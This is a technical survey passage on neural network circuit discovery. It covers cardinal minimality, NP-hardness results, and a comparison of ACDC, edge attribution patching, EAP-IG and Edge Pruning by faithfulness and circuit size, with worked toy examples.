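Even when a test is monotonic, a subset-minimal circuit may not be cardinally minimal. Suppose a model has components $r$, $s$ and $t$, and succeeds if $r$ works or if $s$ and $t$ both work. This test is monotonic because adding components never turns success into failure. A greedy pass that tries $r$ first removes it, since $s$ and $t$ are enough, and must then keep both of them. A pass that tries $s$ first removes $s$ and then $t$, leaving $\{r\}$. Both results are subset-minimal, but the first is twice the size of the second, and the search can't determine whether its result is the smaller one.

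Hadad and colleagues instead look for sets of components that the model can't do without. With a monotonic test, a blocking set is any set whose removal makes the full model fail. In the example, $\{r, s\}$ and $\{r, t\}$ are blocking sets because neither $t$ nor $s$ can do the task alone. The set $\{s, t\}$ is not a blocking set, because $r$ can still do the task.

A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. If it misses some blocking set entirely, it lies inside what remains of the model after removing that set. The remainder fails, so by monotonicity the circuit fails too. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the components outside it form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set. For the blocking sets $\{r, s\}$ and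 $\{r, t\}$, this is $\{r\}$.

Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in general, but good software exists for it. Listing the blocking sets is often the bigger obstacle, so Hadad and colleagues search for them in order of size, up to a limit. If the minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far passes $\Phi$, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. If it doesn't, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In the example, a search limited to single components would find no blocking sets and give a useless bound of 0, but allowing pairs gives the exact answer.

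This bound is valuable because other methods only provide upper bounds. Finding a circuit with 500 edges shows that 500 are enough, but 400 might also be enough, even if several search methods have failed to find anything smaller.

### Proving faithfulness in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested these ideas on four networks, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway views for steering an aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter detects a pattern across the image.

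They ran the same greedy pass with two versions of $\Phi$. The sampled version checked a circuit on three images. For the classifiers, it required the circuit's logit for the right class to be within a tolerance of the model's. The proved version used verification software to prove that this also held for every image within a small distance of those three. Both versions used zero ablation. They then used the verifier to check whether the sampled circuits also met the requirement over the same neighbourhoods. The table gives averages over at least 100 sets of images for each network, excluding cases where the verifier timed out on the sampled circuit.

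| Network | Components in model | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives the MNIST network as having 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

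All the proved circuits are robust by construction, since the search removes a component only when the verifier can prove that the resulting circuit still passes. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the sampled search. On CIFAR-10, the difference is fewer than three filters, although the sampled circuits are robust only 46.5% of the time. The proved search is much slower than the sampled search, which takes less than half a second.

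The sampled circuits were right about the three images, but they were small partly because the test covered so few inputs. Hadad and colleagues enlarged the MNIST neighbourhood by raising the maximum change to any pixel from 0.005 to 0.05. The proved circuits then grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The sampled circuits stayed at 12.6 neurons, but the share that were robust fell from 46% to zero. A component can be unnecessary on one set of inputs and necessary on a slightly larger one, so a claim that a circuit is minimal should specify the inputs.

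Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, found a similar effect when removing inputs, rather than internal parts, from a fixed digit classifier. The classifier reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were necessary to preserve them on all $4^{16}$ possible images. For each of the four additional blocks, some pair of images agreed on all the retained blocks but received different predictions. Most possible images look nothing like digits, so eleven may be the more useful number for somebody who only wants to classify digits.

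In a separate experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the image fixed and allowed the ablated components to take any values they could produce on nearby images. For MNIST, the circuits that provably passed this stricter test had 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. The circuits could be smaller despite the stricter test because values from nearby images are close to the original ones, so the "ablated" neurons still carry most of their usual information. In one run of a later experiment that combined both requirements, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results, the search removed every component and the empty circuit passed. This suggests that a proof over a continuous region can still be a weak test of whether a component contributes anything.

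The later experiment compared the search methods on 50 individual MNIST images. Binary search finished first but stopped at larger circuits, the greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest. Hadad and colleagues considered blocking sets of up to three neurons, which required thousands of calls to the verifier per image. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the hitting set, and in some runs the greedy circuit matched it exactly. If the test is monotonic for this network, those circuits are the smallest possible. This is encouraging for greedy search, but the network has only 34 neurons, far fewer than a language model. A similar search over the edges of GPT-2 small would have to consider more than five trillion sets of three edges.

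### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues studied whether any method could avoid this kind of growth. They treated each neuron in a multi-layer perceptron as a component, and asked whether a given network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that produces the network's output on a given input when run alone. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no algorithm can find one in every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

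They prove this in the appendix to their paper by building a network from a problem already known to be hard. The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all connected to one another, such as $k$ people who are all friends. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and one output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both friends are active, and the output neuron needs at least $k(k-1)/2$ active friendship neurons, which is the number of friendships among $k$ mutual friends.

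For $k = 3$, the output neuron needs three friendships. A circuit of eight neurons has room for only three people besides the input, the output and the three friendships. Three friendships involve only three people when those people are all friends with each other, so a circuit of this size exists only if the graph contains such a group. Groups of three are easy to find, but finding larger groups is hard in general, and any fast method for finding small circuits would also solve that problem.

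This network has four layers, one input and one output however large the graph is, and every connection has a weight of 0 or 1. Making a network shallow therefore does not make the problem easy. Looking only for small circuits does not make it easy either. A researcher can try every set of $u$ neurons in a network of $n$, but the number of sets grows roughly as $n^u$, and under a standard assumption no algorithm can keep the power of $n$ in its running time fixed as $u$ increases.

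The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input instead of one, and even checking a proposed circuit is then hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that seem faithful on a dataset sometimes fail on other inputs. The complexity result shows why researchers generally can't rule out such failures by exhaustive testing, though it can't explain any particular failure.

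Adolfi and colleagues show, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They also rule out a family of efficient algorithms that get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, and several kinds of randomised algorithm. Their results don't exclude an efficient method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary. Such a guarantee would be useful for comparing discovery methods, but no method discussed here has one.

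Several related problems are tractable. As the binary search shows, one can find a quasi-minimal circuit efficiently. Finding the smallest circuit is also tractable when the whole network is small, or when its depth and width are both small, because one can then try every subset. The 34 neurons of the MNIST network have about 17 billion subsets. Given a small set of neurons, one can also efficiently check whether the model still works no matter which combination of them is removed, which is a direct way to look for redundancy. Adolfi and colleagues list the problem of finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size as open.

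### What the hardness results mean in practice

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard, and the networks in the proofs are artificial ones that encode friendship graphs. Trained networks could have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that redundancy might do this, since a search is more likely to succeed when there are many circuits to find. They point out that redundancy would also leave researchers with several competing explanations of the same behaviour. They think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy in general, because existing search methods give inconsistent results. That inference seems weak, since a method can perform badly on an easy problem.

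An NP-complete problem can still be solvable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that one can translate the single-input version into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but existing software often solves it well. This translation isn't possible for the version that covers every input, which they prove is complete for a harder class of problems.

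It is also unclear how far the results apply to circuits in language models. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons. They don't directly cover searches over whole attention heads, or tests that accept approximately correct outputs. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. They also prove that a version of the problem using activations from other inputs is NP-hard, so the difficulty isn't limited to zero ablation.

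Adolfi and colleagues use their results to explain ACDC's mixed record. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unneeded parts. The XOR network shows the same problem without complexity theory, since removing one component at a time leaves five nodes when one is enough. For a circuit in a language model, "minimal" can usually mean only that a particular search found nothing more to remove.

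## How discovery methods produce circuits of different sizes

One could look for a good circuit by fixing a size and searching for the most faithful circuit within it. Bhaskar and colleagues write this problem as

$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\Bigl[D\bigl(p_G(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot\mid x,\tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $\tilde x$ is the paired prompt that supplies the replacement values, usually called the clean and corrupted prompts. The full model and the circuit give probabilities $p_G$ and $p_C$, $D$ is usually the KL divergence, and $c$ is the required sparsity. Solving the problem for every $c$ would give the true frontier.

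Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits. Discovery methods therefore solve an easier problem, and each has its own setting that controls the circuit's size.

### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) takes the model's graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold $\tau$. It starts with the whole graph as the circuit $H$ and works backwards from the output:

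1. Take the next node, going from the output towards the input.
2. For each edge into that node, temporarily replace the edge's value with the corrupted one, run the model, and measure the average KL divergence from the full model.
3. If $D(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{\text{edge}\}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

The rule compares the circuit with and without the edge, given everything the search has already removed. An edge that could have been removed at the start may therefore be necessary later. The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, not the total increase. After $N$ removals, the divergence on the prompts used for the search must be below $N\tau$, but this limit is too loose to be useful. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model with 1,377 edges that completes Python documentation. With $\tau =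 0.005$, it kept 258 edges, and the divergence was 0.33 against a limit of about 5.6. With $\tau = 0.095$, it kept 34 edges, and the divergence was 1.2 against a limit of about 128. A researcher has to run the search to find out how large or faithful the circuit will be.

The same threshold can also have different effects on circuit size in different studies. Conmy and colleagues got 443 edges for IOI with $\tau = 0.00398$, using fifty sentences from one template. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used a different implementation and sentences from fifteen templates, and got 402 edges with $\tau = 0.003$, although a lower threshold would normally keep more edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes a different rule, in which ACDC removes an edge if the metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value. This rule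 would limit the total change in the metric, so the same threshold would generally give a much larger circuit.

The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects its results. It usually tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. For induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads.

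They also recommend KL divergence over the logit difference, which can overshoot the full model's value. An early version maximised the logit difference, and in one run it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the full model. Matching the full model's value instead doesn't solve the problem, because whenever the circuit overshoots, the search discards useful components that it would have kept if the circuit had been below the target.

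ACDC is slow because each test requires running the model on all the prompts. It tests each edge at most once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, or roughly the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly says that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 5.2 hours on one GPU to run ACDC on 200 IOI prompts, and 11.3 hours for 400. Larger circuits tend to take longer to find, presumably because the search continues only through nodes that are still connected to the output.

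### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing every edge at once. Let $L$ be a measure of performance, such as the logit difference. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of removing the edge from $j$ to $i$ is

$$(\tilde y_j - y_j)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

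where $x_i$ is the input to component $i$. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes when that input changes slightly. The formula assumes that the same rate holds all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, which makes it a first-order, or straight-line, approximation.

EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt to get $\tilde y_j$, one on the clean prompt to get $y_j$, and one backward pass to get the gradients. One backward pass is enough because all the edges into an input are terms of the same sum, so they share a gradient. In GPT-2 small, the 32,491 edges lead into only 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the final output. Each edge's score then takes one dot product.

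Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts. They rank the edges by the absolute value of this average, so that harmful edges count too, and keep the top $k$. The researcher chooses $k$ directly, and one ranking gives circuits of every size. EAP took 21 seconds on the same 200 prompts that took ACDC 5.2 hours.

EAP can't use KL divergence as its measure. On the clean prompt with nothing removed, the KL divergence from the full model is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge would score 0. EAP therefore needs a measure designed for the task.

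The scores are also poor estimates of the real effects. When Syed and colleagues compared them on the Python task, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Where the errors were largest, performance changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. But as Makou and colleagues point out, choosing a circuit only requires the scores to be in the right order, so they can be useful even when their magnitudes are wrong.

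Some of the top $k$ edges a researcher selects may have no effect. For example, an edge may come from a node that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit. All of that node's inputs are corrupted, so it outputs its corrupted value, as if it were outside the circuit. An edge into a node with no outgoing edges in the circuit also has no effect.

Hanna and colleagues remove nodes that aren't connected to both the input and the output, which makes the circuit smaller without changing its output. In their experiment on subject-verb agreement, this reduced a circuit found by edge attribution patching (EAP) from 1,000 edges to 807. It removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, because no chain of edges connected the input to the output. A curve plotted against $k$, the number of edges selected, would show circuits at 100 and 200 edges even though none remained after pruning.

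Hanna and colleagues also avoid some of this waste by starting with the output node and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input, which is why the circuits for verb agreement could still disappear.

### EAP with integrated gradients

A gradient describes only small changes. If performance doesn't respond to a small change in an edge's value but collapses after a large one, EAP gives the edge a score near 0. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which borrows an older technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

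$$(\tilde y_j - y_j)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde e + \frac{k}{m}(e-\tilde e)}.$$

Here $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, $m$ is the number of steps, and the expression after the bar is the model's input. If the prompts differ only in one name, the model receives a vector partway between the embeddings of the two names, which doesn't correspond to any word. The prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each vector in one has a counterpart in the other.

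The last point on the path is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with $m = 1$ is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes about five times as long as EAP, though they found that three steps would probably have been enough. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's predictions on the blended prompts differ from those on the clean prompt. The final step still contributes nothing with KL divergence, so only four of the five steps affect the scores.

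The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG works by estimating the effect of each removal more accurately. Its scores correlate better with the measured effects than EAP's do, and it is better at identifying the few dozen most important edges. But its errors are not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges is closer to the ranking by measured effect. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. Including some gradients taken far from the clean prompt seems to matter most.

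EAP-IG sets the circuit's size the same way EAP does. It is the default method in *CircuitKIT*, and Zhang and colleagues use it with five steps and the same selection from the output backwards. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) checked whether disconnected edges had distorted a comparison between EAP-IG and EAP-GP, a newer variant that follows a different path between the prompts. Replacing the plain top $k$ with a selection that keeps the circuit connected did not change which method did better.

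### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, comes closest to solving the original problem directly. It gives every edge a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and changes the input to component $i$ to

$$x_i = \sum_{j}\bigl(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr),$$

where the sum includes the embedded prompt as well as the earlier components. A mask of 1 passes on the clean value, a mask of 0 passes on the corrupted value, and a mask of 0.7 passes on a mixture. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence. Since all the masks change together, the training adjusts each edge in light of which others are currently present, whereas EAP scores each edge as if every other edge were intact.

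This takes more memory than running the model normally. Each component needs its own mixture of the earlier outputs, so the program has to store every output separately instead of adding them all to one residual stream.

A finished circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values that can change gradually. Edge Pruning therefore samples each mask from a distribution called the hard concrete. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

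$$g = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \theta\right), \qquad z = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,g - 0.1)\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The second formula stretches the range slightly and cuts off the ends, so any $g$ below 1/12 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any $g$ above 11/12 gives exactly 1. When $\theta = 0$, each happens about 3% of the time. When $\theta = 4$, the mask is exactly 1 about 92% of the time. Training can thus gradually move an edge's mask from usually being between 0 and 1 to almost always being exactly 0 or 1.

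To control the size, the method adds a penalty for missing a target sparsity $t$:

$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity. This is a Lagrangian term, meaning that the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also change during training, and they grow as long as the masks miss the target. For GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues raise $t$ gradually from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The sparsity usually ends up a little below the target, so they set targets as high as 1.1 to get very small circuits. A sparsity above 1 is impossible, but the target still pushes the masks in the right direction.

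Bhaskar and colleagues found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. A node's mask multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges, so training can remove those edges together. After training, they average all the masks to get the share to keep, then find the cut-off, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, that rounds exactly that share up to 1. The researcher learns how many edges the circuit has only after this rounding.

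The running time depends mainly on the number of training steps. Each run uses 3,000 batches of 32 prompts, 96,000 in total, and repeats prompts if the dataset is smaller than that. A run took 46 minutes with 200 different prompts and 51 minutes with 100,000. For CodeLlama-13B, each run took around 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

### One example through all four methods

Suppose a model's output is

$$f = a + b - ab,$$

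where $a$ and $b$ are the values on two edges. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This is a formula for the redundant pair $\{a, b\}$ from the minimality tests: removing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so its true effect is 0, but removing both gives 0.

EAP uses the gradient of $f$ with respect to $a$, which is $1 - b$. On the clean prompt $b = 1$, so the gradient is 0 and $a$ scores 0. The edge $b$ scores 0 for the same reason. Both scores are accurate, because removing either edge alone has no effect. EAP fails here because the effect of removing one edge alone doesn't show whether the circuit needs at least one of the two.

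**EAP-IG** averages the gradient along the path. If $a$ and $b$ both rise from 0 to 1 in step with the prompt, then at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way the gradient is $1 - \alpha$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

Each edge therefore has a score of ½ in absolute value. With five steps, the gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.4. Averaging the gradients at only the two end points gives exactly ½. A score of ½ is a worse estimate of the effect of removing one edge than EAP's 0, but it correctly shows that both edges are involved. The two scores of ½ also add up to 1, the effect of removing both edges.

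If **ACDC** tests edge $a$ first, it removes $a$, because doing so adds no error, measured as the absolute difference from the full model's output. Removing $b$ would then raise the error from 0 to 1, so ACDC keeps $b$ as long as $\tau$ is at most 1. If it tests $b$ first, it keeps $a$ instead. No positive threshold makes it keep both. ACDC detects that $b$ matters once $a$ is gone, but its result can't show that $a$ would have done just as well, so Bhaskar and colleagues are only partly right that ACDC fails to capture how edges interact.

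**Edge Pruning** gives the two edges masks $p$ and $q$, so the output is $p + q - pq$, which falls short of 1 by $(1-p)(1-q)$. Suppose, to simplify the Lagrangian term, that each unit of mask costs a fixed amount $\lambda$. The total loss is then

$$(1-p)(1-q) + \lambda(p+q).$$

The loss is $2\lambda$ if both edges are kept, $\lambda$ if one is kept, and 1 if neither is, so for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 it is lowest when exactly one edge is kept. Halving both masks gives the same total mask as keeping one edge, but the output is only 0.75, which pushes training towards keeping just one. The loss is the same whichever edge is kept, so the choice depends on the starting values or on chance.

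Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, using a tiny transformer whose output is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$. ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one of the two edges, and EAP found neither. Which edge was found depended on the search order for ACDC and on the initial masks for Edge Pruning. Conmy and colleagues had already reported the same result for ACDC. Chen, Yang and colleagues didn't test EAP-IG, but calculating its scores gives the same values as before. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½, and a five-step approximation gives 0.4.

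Suppose a third edge $c$ independently adds 0.3, so that $f = a + b - ab + 0.3c$ and the full model outputs 1.3. EAP ranks $c$ first because it is the only edge with a non-zero score, while EAP-IG ranks it last.

| Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | Best circuit of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$, output 0.3 | $a$ or $b$, output 1.0 | $a$ or $b$, output 1.0 |
| 2 | $c$ and one of $a$, $b$, output 1.3 | $a$ and $b$, output 1.0 | $c$ and one of $a$, $b$, output 1.3 |
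| 3 | all, output 1.3 | all, output 1.3 | all, output 1.3 |

EAP-IG ranks the best single edge first but ranks a duplicate of it second. EAP picks a bad first edge, and its second is good only because $a$ and $b$ are the only edges tied at 0. If a thousand useless edges also scored 0, its second pick would almost certainly be one of them. ACDC finds the best circuit at both sizes, with a threshold below 0.3 for two edges and between 0.3 and 1 for a single edge.

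Ties at zero occur in practice. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) studied circuits made of features from cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers. It ranked the features by the effect of ablating each one alone, and for most features that effect was zero. On average, about 185 features had a non-zero effect in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. Beyond that point the ranking was random, so a circuit of 800 features included hundreds of arbitrary ones.

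The example also suggests a problem with combining methods. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest. This saves time, and it improved their results on the Python task. But ACDC can only remove edges, so if EAP has already discarded both $a$ and $b$, ACDC can't restore either.

EAP-IG has a related problem, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes for path-based scores in general. The scores come from a path on which all the edges change together, but in the final circuit only the excluded edges are corrupted. Once $a$ is excluded, removing $b$ has an effect of 1, not ½. In a large network the mismatch is hard to predict and may outweigh any benefit from a better path.

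### Nested and non-nested circuits

A family of circuits is nested if every circuit contains all the smaller ones. EAP and EAP-IG produce nested circuits, because the top 200 edges always include the top 100. Hanna and colleagues' selection from the output backwards also produces nested circuits, because it only adds edges. Removing disconnected nodes afterwards keeps the circuits nested, since any route from input to output in the smaller circuit also exists in the larger one.

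With a nested family, a researcher can compute the scores once and then evaluate any number of sizes. If the 200-edge circuit is more faithful than the 100-edge one, the improvement must come from the extra hundred edges. Unlike ACDC's circuits, a nested family also ends with the whole model, which is perfectly faithful. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compared methods at ten sizes, the largest being the whole graph. At that size, ACDC returned the circuit it had selected on validation data, which could be smaller, while every other method returned the full graph.

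But requiring circuits to be nested can exclude the best circuit of a given size. Suppose edge $r$ alone recovers 60% of the model's performance, while $s$ and $t$ together recover all of it but neither recovers any alone. Combining $r$ with only one of them still gives 60%. The best single edge is then $r$, and the best pair is $\{s, t\}$. A nested family that starts with $r$ can't include $\{s, t\}$, so it reaches full performance only with all three edges.

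ACDC and Edge Pruning avoid this restriction by searching again for each size. The circuits they find can differ in unexpected ways, and for ACDC a higher threshold can even produce a larger circuit. Suppose the output is

$$f = r + 0.9\,(1-r)\,s\,t,$$

with all three edges equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Edge $r$ does the task perfectly, and $s$ and $t$ together are a slightly worse backup. ACDC tests $r$ first, and removing it would raise the error by 0.1. With $\tau = 0.05$, it keeps $r$ and then removes $s$ and $t$ at no cost. With $\tau = 0.2$, it removes $r$ and must then keep both $s$ and $t$. The higher threshold has produced a circuit that is twice as large, less faithful, and has no edges in common with the first.

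This example is artificial, and in practice a higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit. But it shows that the circuits from a series of thresholds may not be nested, and that some may be poor compromises between size and faithfulness.

Edge Pruning can find different circuits for the same target. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with twelve random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits for a task were consistent in size and faithfulness, but for most pairs, the edges in both circuits made up only 50% to 70% of the edges in at least one of them. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share 67% to 82% of their edges. Since about a fifth to a third of the edges can change with the seed alone, there is little reason to expect circuits with different targets to be nested. EAP and EAP-IG have almost no such variation.

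Varying the cut-off used to round the masks from a single Edge Pruning run can produce a nested family of circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues mention this as a way to get an exact size. It is probably a poor way to get very different sizes, because training optimised the masks for one target and pushed most of them towards 0 or 1. The order of the edges within each of these two groups may mean very little.

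Tracing a whole curve therefore takes much more computing with some methods than with others. Zhang and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 66 times, with 22 targets and three seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a typical run takes 45 minutes, so 66 runs would take about 50 hours, whereas EAP-IG needs one set of scores. With EAP-IG, a researcher can also produce a circuit at any size between two plotted points by changing $k$. With ACDC or Edge Pruning, each point comes from a separate search, and a line between two points passes through sizes at which the method may never have found a circuit.

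## Comparing methods by their faithfulness–size curves

Each discovery method can produce circuits of many sizes, so comparing methods requires a standard that works across sizes. The first papers on automated discovery scored a method by how many edges it recovered from circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Later comparisons have mostly measured faithfulness directly and plotted it against size.

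### Recovering hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated discovery as classifying each edge in the model as inside or outside the circuit, with a hand-found circuit as the reference. The true-positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the method's size setting varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing.

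The reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 of the 32,923 edges counted in GPT-2 small. Suppose a method keeps 500 edges, 400 of them in the reference. Its true-positive rate is 38% and its false-positive rate is 0.3%. If it keeps 2,000 edges, 900 of them in the reference, the rates are 86% and 3.5%. The larger circuit looks excellent on an ROC curve, although 1,100 of its 2,000 edges are not in the reference.

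Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they adapted to find circuits. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over nodes, and head importance scoring ranks nodes by a gradient estimate. The table gives the AUC for edges when each method optimised either KL divergence or the task's performance metric.

| Task | Objective | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
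| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Python documentation | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence, ACDC ranks first on all three tasks. With the task's own measure, it falls below random guessing on Greater-Than, the task of completing a date range with a later year. The type of ablation matters just as much. Using zero ablation instead of corrupted values lowers ACDC's AUC on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539.

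Syed and colleagues used the same test to argue that EAP outperforms ACDC. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. They also found that EAP's scores depend on an edge's role. Edges from the name movers, which write directly to the output, mostly had clearly negative scores. Edges from the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads had scores centred on zero, so a strict cut-off would tend to discard them.

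### Problems with the reference circuits

A hand-found circuit is a doubtful standard because researchers can include edges that do nothing and miss edges that matter. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit mainly as groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues turned this into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next and adding all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. Many of the edges were therefore included by assumption.

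The references are not especially faithful either. On the prompts Conmy and colleagues used, the IOI reference has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the model and a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the model's 4.11. The 37-edge reference for the Python task is much worse, with a KL divergence of 1.1. Its mean logit difference is −1.6, compared with the full model's 0.48, so it tends to score a wrong variable name above the right one. A method with a perfect ROC score would reproduce this failure. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit that is clearly a better account of the model, with a KL divergence of 0.67 and a logit difference of 0.32, but each of its edges outside the reference counts as a false positive.

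Some of ACDC's apparent mistakes may also be corrections to the manual circuit. On the Python task, ACDC kept head 1.0, which the original manual circuit lacked. The researchers who found that circuit later added the head to improve it. ACDC left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which are in the manual circuit but turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts.

Even a flawless reference might not be the only good circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that repeated discovery runs on one task return different circuits, and that the overlap shrinks further when counting only edges common to all 20 runs. As Syed and colleagues point out, the test also can't be used for behaviours that people haven't already worked out, which is where automated discovery would be most useful.

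Researchers can avoid unreliable references by building models whose circuits they know in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tested methods on 16 small transformers of this kind. EAP-IG had the highest median AUC when the ROC curves used circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. The paper's own method, a neural network trained to predict which edges belong to a circuit, had a median AUC of 0.946. But when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, a median of only 53% of the edges it chose were correct. ACDC and EAP did better on this measure despite slightly lower AUCs. The true circuits contained a median of only 5.7% of the edges, so a low false-positive rate could still mean many wrong edges, as in the invented example above.

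### Overlap does not ensure faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit that resembles the hand-found circuit also behaves like the model. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes. It was 51% faithful for Greater-Than and 0% faithful for IOI, where 0% is no better than corrupting every edge.

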